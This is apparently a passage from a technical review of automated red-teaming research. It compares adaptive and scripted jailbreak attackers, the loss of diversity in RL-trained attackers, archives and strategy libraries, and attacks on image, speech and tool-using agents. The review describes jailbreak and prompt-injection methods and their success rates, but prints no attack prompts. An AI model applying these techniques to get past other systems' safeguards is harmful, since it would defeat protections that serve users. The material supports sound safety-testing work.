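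| Target | HarmBench, reads replies | HarmBench, fixed script | AdvBench, reads replies | AdvBench, fixed script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.0% | 84.5% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 82.0% | 71.5% | 90.8% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.5% | 79.5% | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.0% | 75.5% | 88.3% | 96.6% |

On HarmBench, the attacker that reads replies did better than the fixed script against all four targets, by 6.5 to 10.5 points, and each gap is at least slightly larger than its margin of error. On AdvBench, the fixed script did better against three of the four. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests that scripts fit the training goals too closely, while an attacker that adapts at each turn handles new goals better.

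That would be a useful result if the replies were the cause, but the reply-reading attacker also trained against a stronger target, GPT-4.1, and got separate rewards for each turn and for its own prompts. Any of these could have helped it generalise. In particular, the same study found that training against a relatively strong target produced attacks that transferred better. (Its attacks also became less varied as training went on.)

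As with SEMA, a clean test needs a second attacker that differs only in whether it sees the target's replies. DialTree's training program could produce one by blanking out every reply in the attacker's input. That attacker would still learn from the target's behaviour through the reward, so any gap between the two attackers that persisted across several random seeds would measure what seeing live replies adds.

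## Diversity and coverage of the attacks

Feedback makes an attacker repeat what worked, and a crude model shows how quickly this can narrow the search. Suppose that an attacker has two strategies, one that succeeds 30% of the time and one that succeeds 20% of the time, and at first uses each for half of its attacks. After every round it copies its successes, so a strategy's share of the next round equals its share of the last round's successes. After t rounds, the better strategy's share is

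$$\frac{1.5^t}{1.5^t+1},$$

which is 60% after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. Overall success rises only from 25% to just under 30%. For those five points, the attacker has all but given up a strategy that works one time in five, and the weakness behind it disappears from the results.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* notes that automated attackers often produce attacks that are new but don't work, so a method for making attacks more varied must also keep them effective.

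### When narrowing sets in

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, studied three training runs in which an attacker and a defender adapted to each other. In each round of training, the attacker, built on Qwen2.5-14B, wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 behaviours. The defender, a smaller model called Phi-4-mini, answered them, and the attacker's only reward was a classifier's yes-or-no verdict. After every two updates to the attacker, the defender trained on some of the attacks that had beaten it. The attacker's instructions contained no strategies or examples, so it had to come up with its own.

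After each update, the attacker also wrote eight attacks on each of 26 other behaviours. If d_b(u) is the average embedding distance between the attacks on behaviour b after update u, the share of the original spread that remains is

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

Tava calls this attack diversity retention, and treats 0.75, the loss of a quarter of the spread, as the mark of reduced diversity.

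| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First update with retention below 0.75 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Start of three checks in a row clearly below 0.75 | 22 | 22 | 20 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| First-attempt success, before and after training | 4%, 73% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 81% |

Diversity rose at first in two of the runs, to 1.41 after one update and 1.66 after two, so a shorter experiment could have suggested that training made the attacks more varied. The later onset dates are less certain than they look, because training stopped at update 24, so update 22 was the last at which three checks in a row could begin. Tava also decided to stop after seeing low values in all three runs, which made a finding of reduced diversity more likely.

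To look for the cause, Tava (2026, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*) ran the same set-up three more times, once with an adapting defender, once with a frozen one, and once with an adapting defender and the attacker's learning rate halved.

| | Adapting defender | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
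| First update below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Share of attacks that succeed after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Tava concludes that an adapting defender delays narrowing by about six updates but doesn't prevent it. The evidence for the delay is weaker than the evidence that narrowing still happens. All three runs of the earlier study had an adapting defender, and they crossed 0.75 at updates 10 to 12, about as early as the frozen arm did here. The two arms here also differed by 0.16 at update 2, before the first defender update, when their settings were still identical.

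Tava compares the frozen arm with all four adapting runs at update 12 and finds it 3.0 standard deviations below their mean. With only four runs to compare against, an ordinary t-test would require a gap of about 3.6 standard deviations to reach the 5% significance level. A delay is plausible, but confirming it would require more frozen runs.

The slower attacker kept more of its diversity partly because it had learned less. When 50–60% of attacks succeeded, its diversity retention averaged 0.71, compared with 0.87 for the attacker with the normal learning rate and an adapting defender.

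The records resemble the crude model. From the first update, successful attacks were closer together than the full set of attacks. In the first 12 updates, an attack whose nearest neighbour in the previous round had succeeded was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed. By the last four updates, 83–88% of the attacks in the adapting arm opened with the same four words. Late in training, attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time, but the others, which the attacker had nearly abandoned, still succeeded 52% of the time. Tava never changed the reward, however, so the experiment doesn't prove that the reward caused the narrowing.

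### What diversity measures miss

Runs 1 and 3 of the first study lost almost the same amount of spread, but they differed in their mix of strategies, which the embedding distances alone don't show. In run 1, 79% of the final successes used a single strategy, while run 3's were divided among four main strategies, none with more than 32%. On the evenness scale from 0 to 1, run 1 ended between 0.29 and 0.38, and run 3 stayed between 0.60 and 0.71 throughout.

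Counting shared word sequences would have missed even more of the loss of diversity. In the second study, the embedding distance between attacks on the same behaviour fell by about half in two arms, but a measure based on three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its starting value. That measure started near its maximum because attacks on the same behaviour had few such sequences in common.

Training made the attacks longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, final retention in the first study rose from 0.61–0.63 to 0.68–0.72.

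A larger problem is that embeddings mostly encode the subject of the request. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity of pairs of attack prompts. With one embedding model, it averaged 0.72 for the same request and strategy, 0.65 for the same request with different strategies, and 0.35 for different requests with the same strategy. Changing the request lowered the average similarity about five times as much as changing the strategy.

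Suppose that an attacker first writes four attacks on one request about fraud, using four strategies. Later it writes one attack on each of four fraud requests, always using the same strategy. With these averages, the comparison comes out as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1 | 4 |
| Strategies | 4 | 1 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Combinations of harm category and strategy covered | 4 | 1 |

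The distance nearly doubles while coverage falls by three-quarters. Four requests about fraud would be closer together than the unrelated requests that gave the 0.65 figure, but the increase in distance would disappear only if they were almost as close as four attacks on a single request.

Comparing only attacks on the same request avoids this. With all AdvBench requests pooled, the average distance was 0.30 for ADV-LLM, an older attacker, not far below CoFiBreak's 0.37. Within each request, ADV-LLM scored 0.07 and CoFiBreak 0.27. Song and colleagues prefer a third method, which removes the part of each embedding that identifies the request and then measures the distance between what is left.

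### Rewarding the attacker for being different

The simplest countermeasure is to withhold the reward for prompts that the attacker has already found, as *Diversity seeking techniques for red teaming large language model* does. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, instead used a GFlowNet, a training method that makes the probability of a prompt proportional to its reward. In the two-strategy example, such an attacker would settle into using the strategies 60% and 40% of the time instead of giving up the weaker one.

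In 2024, Beutel and colleagues also showed the attacker its own past attacks and rewarded it for writing one that differed from them. They removed the goal from the embeddings before measuring similarity, so the attacker couldn't earn the reward just by changing the subject. The attacks became more varied and remained effective. Later methods specify more precisely what should vary.

### An archive of harm categories and attack styles

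One way to keep attacks diverse is to store them in an archive, a grid with a row for each harm category and a column for each attack style. Each cell keeps the most harmful prompt found so far for that category and style. A mediocre prompt is therefore kept if it is the first in its cell, whereas a single ranking of all prompts would discard it.

Rainbow Teaming introduced this approach to red-teaming in 2024. Its attacker sees one prompt from the archive and rewrites it towards a chosen category and style. More than 90% of its attacks succeeded against the models available then, including Llama 2 and Llama 3.

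In Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, or QDRT, Wang and colleagues trained attackers with an archive. The attacker sees a description of the category and style it should produce, but none of the archived prompts, which the program uses only as training data. For a prompt x with requested category c and style s, the reward is the average over the target's replies y of

$$p(c\mid x,y)\;p(s\mid x)\;r(x,y),$$

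where r is the harmfulness of the reply and the other two factors are the judges' probabilities that the category and style match the request. A harmful reply in the wrong category or style earns little. Four small attackers, built on GPT-2, divide the styles among themselves.

The table gives the share of the 154 cells that each method filled:

| Method | Category and style in the instructions | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
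|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | Yes | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | No | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNet | No | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning on example attacks | No | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Fine-tuning on example attacks | Yes | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| QDRT | Yes | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The attacker trained with plain reinforcement learning had lower coverage than the fine-tuned model it started from, as expected from the narrowing studies. When given the category and style, a fine-tuned attacker matched or beat the GFlowNet without any reinforcement learning. Rainbow Teaming's figures were low partly because it started from the raw prompts, while the trained attackers learned from a version that PAIR had improved.

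A filled cell needn't contain a successful attack. Wang and colleagues also report each archive's total harmfulness. Dividing that total by the number of filled cells gives an average between 0 and 1, which on the three targets is about 0.69, 0.62 and 0.86 for QDRT and 0.70, 0.67 and 0.82 for the GFlowNet. QDRT's prompts were therefore about as harmful as the GFlowNet's, and its advantage came from filling more cells.

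QDRT's training rewarded it for satisfying the same style judge that measured its coverage. When Wang and colleagues had another model relabel the styles, QDRT's total harmfulness fell by 2–10% but remained the highest on every target. They kept the original harmfulness scores, so the relabeling checks the style labels, not whether the attacks worked.

### Separate rewards for strategy and content

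Like SEMA's, CoFiBreak's attacker receives only the harmful request and writes the whole conversation in advance. It is given no past attacks and no style to aim for, so any pressure towards variety has to come from the reward.

During training, the attacker writes a group of conversations for each request, and a judge labels the strategies in every turn. One reward favours strategies that the rest of the group neglects. If p_k is strategy k's share of the labels in one conversation and p̄_k is its average share in the group, the main part of this reward is

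$$-\sum_k p_k\ln\bar p_k.$$

If the group uses one strategy 80% of the time and another 20%, a conversation that uses only the common one scores 0.22, and one that uses only the rare one scores 1.61. A separate reward measures how far a conversation's content is from that of other conversations, once the request is removed from the embeddings. This discourages reusing the same persona or format under a different strategy label. Only conversations that the judge rates as harmful enough can earn either reward.

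Song and colleagues trained the attacker against Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on several models. These are the shares of AdvBench requests on which at least one of ten attempts succeeded:

| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | 97.1% | 24.4% | 26.9% | 0.17 |
| Crescendo | 85.8% | 36.0% | 17.7% | 0.26 |
| TROJail | 65.8% | 11.0% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
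| CoFiBreak | 98.8% | 71.0% | 20.0% | 0.36 |

CoFiBreak roughly doubled SEMA's diversity and did much better than SEMA on Claude Opus 4.6. It did worse than SEMA on GPT-5-mini in this test, but better on HarmBench, where it scored 35.2% to SEMA's 23.3%.

The diversity column favors CoFiBreak because its training rewarded almost the same quantity. Song and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using a separate list of 397 fine-grained strategies. They counted how many different strategies appeared among equal numbers of successful attacks, since any attacker finds more strategies if it has more successes. CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many as SEMA on GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The strategies that worked best also differed between the models, so an attacker specialized for one model could easily miss the weaknesses of another.

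Song and colleagues tested parts of the reward on 30 HarmBench requests, with five attempts each:

| Version | Success per attempt | Diversity within a request |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 66.7% | 0.259 |
| No strategy reward | 57.3% | 0.235 |
| No content reward | 60.0% | 0.177 |
| Diversity rewards for failed attacks too | 41.3% | 0.321 |

Removing either diversity reward also seemed to lower success, but by less than the margin of error of about 11 points. The last row shows a clearer drop. When failed attacks could earn the diversity rewards, the attacker became more varied but much less successful. Roughly doubling the weight on diversity had a similar effect, lowering success within five attempts from 93.3% to 73.3%.

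### Strategy libraries

A library keeps old strategies available even when the attacker isn't using them. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts its library with 47 published jailbreak methods, each turned into a program called a skill. A coding agent reads the skills and the full records of their successes and failures. It then revises a skill, combines two of them or invents a new one. New versions stay in the library if they beat the skills they came from.

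The agent added 65 skills. Its revisions improved 44 of the 47 originals and raised their average success from 18.8% to 47.3% on the four models used for development. That comparison favours the new versions, because the same 50 requests were used to select and score them. On 50 new requests and seven models, the best evolved skills averaged 76.3%, compared with 38.5% for the best originals.

Three of the seven models had played no part in development, and there the gains were uneven. Averaging each group of skills separately on each model gives:

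| | GLM-5.3 Flash | MiniMax M3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five best original skills | 27% | 40% | 46% |
| Eleven best evolved skills | 61% | 87% | 45% |

On Gemini, evolution brought no average gain. One skill that had succeeded 96.5% of the time in development succeeded only 12% of the time on Gemini. Another went from 78% in development to 84% on Gemini, the highest rate of any skill tested there. If the library had kept only the skills with the highest success rates in development, it would have lost this one.

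When a coding agent could choose and adapt skills freely within ten queries per request, it found an average of 2.6 different skills that worked on the same request. Ma and colleagues also varied the library available to an agent called Kimi-Code when attacking Gemini, though with only 20 requests:

| Library | Success within 1 query | Within 5 | Within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 25% |
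| Original skills | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Original and evolved skills | 45% | 60% | 75% |

Without a library, the attacker succeeded on only one more request with ten queries than with one. After ten queries, the full library's 50-point lead over no library is well outside the margin of error, but its 25-point lead over the original skills is not.

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) includes diversity in the score shown to the attacker. The attacker, a coding agent, edits a program that generates attacks, then receives a detailed report and an overall score. Success makes up 60% of the score. Embedding diversity, novelty, coverage of harm categories and coverage of targets each make up 10%.

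Two arms of an experiment against GPT-4.1 limited what the agent could change. Over the last 13 of 30 rounds, average success was 46% when the agent could adjust only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add strategies to a library, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. In the library arm, the agent added seven strategies, but each made the attacks novel for only one or two rounds, and diversity levelled off at about 0.40 despite the additions.

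The scoring rule helps explain why. If diversity fell from 0.40 to zero, that term would lower the agent's score by only 0.04 points, which a seven-point rise in success would offset. The novelty term compares attacks only with those of the last three rounds, so a strategy can count as new again once the agent hasn't used it for three rounds. In the two main runs, the agent found hundreds of successful attacks, but three techniques produced 90% of them in one run and two produced 97% in the other.

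Those runs also illustrate how the choice of targets shapes a collection of attacks. The prompts developed against four weaker models succeeded 40% of the time on five new models, but between 3% and 88% on individual ones. The prompts developed against two stronger models averaged 36% and reached 40–45% on four of the five. (The article's text gives different averages, but these follow from its table.)

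### Examples in the attacker's instructions

Example attacks could widen a search by showing the attacker ideas it wouldn't have had, or narrow it by anchoring the attacker to those examples. In PAIR, removing the examples cut the success rate against Vicuna from 93% to 76%. Chao and colleagues also had the impression that attacks were more direct and less creative without them, though they didn't measure this. This suggests that the examples widened the search, at least for Mixtral, which was a good attacker in 2023 but is weak now.

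More varied instructions didn't lead to much more variety in the successful attacks. PAIR gives its streams three strategies, each with its own examples, but role-play accounted for 82 of the 88 successes in the main test against Vicuna.

There is also some evidence that examples anchor the attacker. Padmakumar and colleagues found that attackers trained on a single goal sometimes copied their example, while those trained on many goals, each with its own example, used the material better. Beutel and colleagues also gave their attacker a different example for each goal. Showing the same examples every time may therefore be a greater danger than showing examples at all.

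Running PAIR with new examples for each stream, with the fixed set, and with no examples would test this directly. The useful measure would be the number of different strategies among equal numbers of successes, as in the CoFiBreak study, because a higher success rate could come from copying a good example. Leaving examples out wouldn't prevent narrowing, since Tava's attackers never saw any and still converged on a single opening.

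## Images, speech and tool use

Most of the attackers described so far exchange text with their targets, so they can read whatever the target wrote. Many systems also accept images or sound, or respond with an image or an action. A text-only attacker can still write a prompt for an image generator or a script for a voice assistant, but it can't see the image or hear how the script sounded.

When the target works with images, speech or tools, the designer can give the attacker three kinds of information. The first is how the attack is delivered and answered, for example that the target is an image generator that expects short descriptive phrases. The second is a text version of the result, as a caption, a transcript or a log of actions. The third is the result itself, if the attacker can process the medium.

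Telling the attacker which medium is involved takes almost no effort, and doing so unclearly can waste a whole test. This happened when Padmakumar and colleagues' instructions didn't make clear that the reply had to contain an image. *Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses separate instructions for each medium. When the attacker refines its text, the instructions describe the target as a language model. When it adds a picture, they explain that the target also takes images and that another model, Stable Diffusion, will draw whatever the attacker describes. Nobody seems to have measured how much stating the medium helps by itself.

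A text rendering costs more to produce and always leaves something out.

| Result | Text rendering | What the rendering can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Caption | How graphic the picture is, and any detail the captioner ignored |
| Video | Captions of single frames | The order and timing of events |
| Speech | Transcript | Tone, pace and the speaker's voice |
| Other sound | Description | Whether a listener would recognise the sound |
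| An agent's work | Final reply | Failed tool calls and changes to files or accounts |
| An agent's work | Action log | The agent's reasons, and effects that the log doesn't record |

The information lost by describing an output in text matters most when the harm lies in what the description leaves out. *TEAR* (2025), a red-teaming method for video generators, searches for harmless-sounding prompts that lead to a harmful sequence of actions. The caption of each frame could seem harmless even when the video as a whole is harmful.

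### Image generators

The attacker in Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues' *FLIRT* (2023) is a small text model that writes each new prompt by imitating a short list of examples. It never sees the resulting images. Two classifiers check each image, and a program uses their results to decide whether the new prompt should replace one of the examples. Against Stable Diffusion, 85% of the prompts succeeded when the program kept the highest-scoring examples, but only 57% were unique. When it replaced only the most recent example, 63% succeeded and 94% were unique.

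*ART* (2024) added the Guide, a model that views the image and writes advice for a text-only Writer, which revises the prompt. The classifiers judge the images only after the last round, so neither model is told whether an attempt succeeded.

In *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of feedback. A single vision-language model receives the prompt, the image and the classifiers' verdicts on both. It describes what went wrong, plans a change and rewrites the prompt in the short, tag-like style that suits image generators. They report success rates above 75% within three rounds and above 90% in five or more. They criticise FLIRT for ignoring the content of the image and ART for lacking feedback, but their attacker was also trained on more than 6,000 example conversations, so the results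 don't show which change helped.

*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a more even comparison. It introduces an attacker called ADVPIE and tests it alongside the two older methods, using the same 7-billion-parameter vision-language model as the base for all three. An attempt succeeds if a text filter accepts the prompt and a judge finds the image harmful. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

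| | FLIRT | ART | ADVPIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the image | No | The Guide does | Yes |
| Gets a verdict on the image | Only through the choice of examples | No | Yes, with scores and reasons |
| Safe Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 33.3% | 21.3% | 30.5% |
| Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 30.0% | 21.4% | 32.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 50.1% | 45.1% | 57.8% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 49.3% | 43.8% | 58.7% |
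| Stable Diffusion's commercial API | 38.3% | 40.1% | 50.5% |

FLIRT did better than ART on all four open models, so showing the attacker a verdict instead of the picture worked at least as well here. But the methods also differ in other ways. For example, FLIRT starts from prompts that people wrote to produce unsafe images, while ART starts from a harmless prompt.

ADVPIE's judge gives the attacker a safety label, a score and a written reason for both the prompt and the image. The attacker also receives guidance based on the scores, which consists of a list of the most successful prompts so far and a comparison of the last two attempts. Ma, Han and colleagues tested removing parts of this feedback on one harm category and one target, Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1.

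| What the attacker received | Success, Gemma as judge | Success, LLaVA Guard as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Image and all feedback | 37.7% | 36.7% |
| Image and feedback without written reasons | 30.5% | 28.8% |
| Image and feedback without score-based guidance | 21.8% | 21.3% |
| Image alone | 27.3% | 25.7% |

The feedback added about 10 points to what the attacker got from the image. Gemma also steered the search, but LLaVA Guard didn't, and its figures fell by about as much. The percentages are consistent with a total of 600 prompts, which gives a margin of error of roughly 5 points by the usual formula. The true margin is wider, because the prompts come from only 30 starting points and each builds on earlier attempts. Chance could therefore explain the odd result that partial feedback did worse than none.

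The "image alone" attacker still got some help from the judge. ADVPIE also directly raises the attacker's probability of using words that appeared in high-scoring prompts, and it kept doing so when the written feedback was off. Turning off this adjustment but keeping the written feedback lowered success to 24.5%. The 10-point drop with "image alone" therefore probably understates how much the attacker depends on the judge.

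This ablation measures how much a judge helps an attacker that can see the image. Because every version keeps the image, the ablation doesn't measure the benefit of seeing it.

The judge's ratings of the images may also be unreliable. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Gemma rated 57.8% of ADVPIE's attempts as successes, but when three people reviewed a sample, a majority rated only 12.0% as successes. The reviewers also had to decide whether the prompt looked harmless, which explains some of the gap. ADVPIE still did best by their ratings. However, an attacker that relies on such a judge may direct much of its search towards images that most people would consider acceptable.

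### Targets that read images

When the target accepts images, the attacker has to produce an image as well as a message. In *IDEATOR* (2024), a vision-language model writes a message and a description of an image, and Stable Diffusion draws the image. The target receives the pair in a new conversation. For its next attempt, the attacker sees the image it used and the target's reply. Arondight, also from 2024, instead trained a language model to write harmful queries linked to malicious images.

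IDEATOR varies the number of parallel streams and the number of attempts in each. In the top row, the attacker makes every attempt blind, while in the other rows it can learn from one or two failures. The figures are success rates on 100 requests from AdvBench.

| Attempts per stream | 1 stream | 3 streams | 5 streams | 7 streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% | 78% | 85% |
| 2 | 55% | 76% | 87% | 92% |
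| 3 | 68% | 80% | 90% | 94% |

Three attempts in sequence succeeded on 68% of the requests and three blind attempts on 64%, a difference well within the 13-point margin. Seven blind attempts reached 85%, compared with 80% for nine attempts in three streams. Longer streams therefore helped about as much as extra blind attempts would, and seeing the image and the reply had no clear benefit. This may not hold for current models, because the attacker and target were both MiniGPT-4, which is weak by today's standards and complied with 35% of the requests when asked directly.

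Letting the attacker control the image has a clearer effect than letting it see the image. IDEATOR succeeded on 85% of requests with its images alone, 86% with its text alone and 94% with both. In *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026), removing the attacker's image-manipulation tools lowered success by 18.4% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 27.5% on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Both experiments restricted what the attacker could send but not what it saw afterwards.

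Newer work keeps this loop but uses stronger attackers. *PHANTOM* (2026) rebuilds IDEATOR around a Qwen3.5 model, with at most three image–text pairs per conversation. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) trains the attacker, so that what the attacker learns can carry over to other requests. The training updates the language part of the model and leaves the vision part unchanged.

### Speech and sound

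Speech is the clearest example of what a text rendering loses, because an experimenter can change the delivery without changing the words. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026), one synthetic voice reads the same text in a neutral, panicked, angry, fast or whispered style. An attacker that read only the transcripts would see five identical attempts and couldn't explain why one worked and another failed.

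Delivery can make a sizeable difference to an attack's success. In *Now You Hear Me* (2026), converting written jailbreaks to neutral speech raised success by 3–5%, and a more forceful delivery added another 10–20%. For plain harmful requests, an urgent tone raised success only from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Tone seems to strengthen attacks that already work but do little for requests that the target easily recognises as harmful.

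*ARENA* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive attacker for targets that accept text and sound together. The attacker is a text model that receives no audio. It writes a harmless-looking question and either a script for a speech synthesiser or a description for a sound generator. Before sending the question, the program gives the target the clip and asks what the clip contains. An in-loop judge then assesses the target's reply to the question, and the attacker receives that reply, the type of failure and advice on what to change.

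Instead of listening to the clip, the attacker can ask the target to describe it. This is more useful than a transcript of the script, which shows only what the attacker meant to send, because the attack depends on how the target interpreted the audio. The clip needs to change if the target mistook a break-in for crowd noise, but if the target identified the sound correctly and still refused, the problem is more likely the question.

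ARENA succeeded on 68–88% of 520 AdvBench requests, depending on the target, according to a held-out judge. Without refinement, it succeeded on only 23–30%, so He and colleagues credit the feedback for much of its success. But refinement also raises the number of attempts from one to as many as 31. They may be right that the attacker does more than sample extra prompts, but they didn't give a blind attacker the same number of tries.

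They also tested how much the sound itself matters, by generating several clips from one description and stopping at the first that worked.

| Target | 1 clip | 16 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 70% | 95% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 59% | 96% |
| MiMo-Audio | 49% | 85% |

He and colleagues conclude that clips with the same caption can have very different effects. This is plausible, but the target's answers also vary by chance, so playing one clip 16 times would probably have raised the success rate too. Comparing that increase with the one from using different clips would show how much of the gain came from differences between the clips.

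None of these studies removes only the picture or the sound from the attacker's input, and no such ablation seems to have been published. ARENA couldn't run one because its attacker receives no audio.

### What a trace adds to an agent's reply

An execution trace is a record of an agent's messages, its tool calls and the results they returned. Some traces also include the agent's reasoning or the final state of its files and accounts. *T-MAP* (2026), a search method for attacking tool-using agents, uses the trace to sort attempts into four levels:

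| Level | What the trace shows |
|---|---|
| Refused | No tool calls |
| Error | Tool calls that failed, for example because a permission was missing |
| Weak success | Working tool calls that completed only part of the harmful task |
| Realised | The whole harmful task |

This is finer than Ge and colleagues' labels, which put errors and partial successes together under Failure. An agent's final reply may not reveal the level, since the agent can agree to a request and then fail to carry it out. In T-MAP's tests with a browser-controlling agent, the agent refused 41% of one search method's best prompts and fully realised only 3%. The other 56% fell in between, and a judge that read only the reply could easily mistake them for successes.

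The main experiment compares four methods of attacking agents built on GPT-5-mini. Each method generates 300 prompts in each of five environments to cover 64 combinations of harm category and attack style, and only the best prompt for each combination counts.

| Method | What guides the next prompt | Refused | Realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind repeats | Nothing from earlier attempts | 63.1% | 10.0% |
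| Refinement | The trace of the last prompt for the same combination, and the judge's analysis | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Standard evolution | A successful prompt from another combination, without its trace | 23.1% | 32.5% |
| T-MAP | Analysis of a successful and a failed trace, and a record of which tool sequences work | 12.5% | 57.8% |

The attacker gained 5.6 points over blind repeats when it read the trace of its own failure, just above the margin of about 5. It gained 22.5 points when it borrowed a success from elsewhere, without seeing any trace. This fits the earlier evidence that lessons from other tasks often help more than the last failure on the same task. T-MAP gained a further 25 points, which suggests that traces help most when they explain why something worked. But T-MAP also adds its record of tool sequences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the analysis. The judge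 reads the trace in every arm and decides which prompts to keep, so the attacker in standard evolution also benefits from traces without seeing them.

Researchers can also use traces to count different courses of action, not just different wordings. T-MAP found an average of 21.8 distinct successful tool sequences per environment, compared with 12.8 for standard evolution. About 60% of the successes were distinct with either method, so most of T-MAP's lead comes from succeeding more often.

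Feedback of this kind may also need a good starting point. In *IterInject* (2026), refining a benchmark's original injection succeeded 18.3% of the time, and using prepared templates without refinement succeeded 24.2% of the time. Refining the templates raised the success rate to 66.7%, though refinement also involves more attempts. Adding the full history of earlier attempts raised the rate only to 69.2%.

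### An attacker that tests explanations

In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) use traces to find out why an attack works. Their system, AHA, tests the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on three benchmarks. One model plays several attacker roles. In one role, it proposes a weakness and states what evidence would disprove it. In another, it writes an attack based on that proposal. After the run, in a third role, it compares the trace with the proposal and marks the proposal confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. The system keeps explanations that pass repeated tests.

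One of its explanations is that an agent may accept a claim of ownership in place of real authorisation. An agent that checks who the owner is would be evidence against this. Such a check might not appear in the final reply, but it would appear in a trace.

Mao and colleagues specify who sees what on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Attacker, in advance | Attacker, after each attempt | Judge alone |
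|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard (harmful requests over several messages) | The harmful request and its category | Verdict, messages, tool calls and results, reasoning, final answer | The benchmark's own attack and notes on its method |
| AgentDyn (prompt injection) | The user's task, the attacker's goal, the tools and the starting environment | Verdict, messages, tool calls and results, final answer, final environment | The correct tool calls for both tasks and the rule for success |
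| DTap (both kinds) | The task, the attacker's goal, the tools and the system prompt | Verdict, messages, tool calls and results, final answer, final state of the services | The benchmark's own attack, the checking program and the services' secrets |

It is important that the attacker doesn't see the benchmark's own attacks, because it could copy them and appear to have discovered something. The role that writes the attack doesn't see the trace either, only the proposed weakness and the case details, so anything the system learns from a trace can reach that role only as a written explanation.

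The paper's threat model hides the target's private instructions from the attacker. However, the attacker can read the system prompt on DTap, and on AgentHazard the trace includes the agent's reasoning. The results are therefore weaker evidence of what an ordinary user could find.

For the final test, Mao and colleagues froze the explanations and allowed one attack on each new case, without feedback. AHA succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best competing method, AUTORISE. As with SIR's frozen library, the attacker still benefited from what it had learned from earlier traces after it could no longer see any.

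Some of AHA's lead came from a stronger model. AHA ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while the other methods used Qwen-3.7-Max to write attacks during the search. When Mao and colleagues also ran AHA on Qwen, against one target, its success on AgentHazard fell from 85.6% to 70.0%, level with the best of the four methods in that comparison. AHA still led by 11 points on AgentDyn and 1 point on DTap.

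The ablations show that the form of the explanation matters. Removing the requirement to state what would disprove a proposal lowered success by an average of 13.4 points. No ablation replaced the trace with the agent's final reply, so the value of the trace is unknown. The CoER experiment comes closest to this test, but it removed the attacker's history along with the traces.

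## Choosing and testing the attacker's access

How much the attacker should see depends on what the tester wants to find out.

| Purpose of the test | Suitable access | Result that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the risk from outsiders | What an outsider could see, including any practice beforehand | Success within a realistic number of tries |
| Find the worst failures | Anything that helps | The failures themselves |
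| Compare models | The same for every model | Differences between models |
| Produce training data | Whatever yields varied, valid attacks | Diversity and coverage |

An outsider's access depends on the kind of attack. Someone chatting with a bot sees its replies and refusals, but someone who plants an instruction on a web page can't watch the agent run, though they may notice if the attack sends them money. If the agent is a commercial product, they can first practise on their own copy and read everything it shows its user.

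OpenAI describes GPT‑Red's access as that of a realistic attacker. GPT‑Red may change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and automatic checks reject attacks that break this rule. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text where its attack will go. After querying the target, it sometimes sees the whole run, often with token probabilities. The limits on what it can change seem realistic, but few outsiders would know what a user had just asked an agent to do. GPT‑Red's success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often outsiders would succeed.

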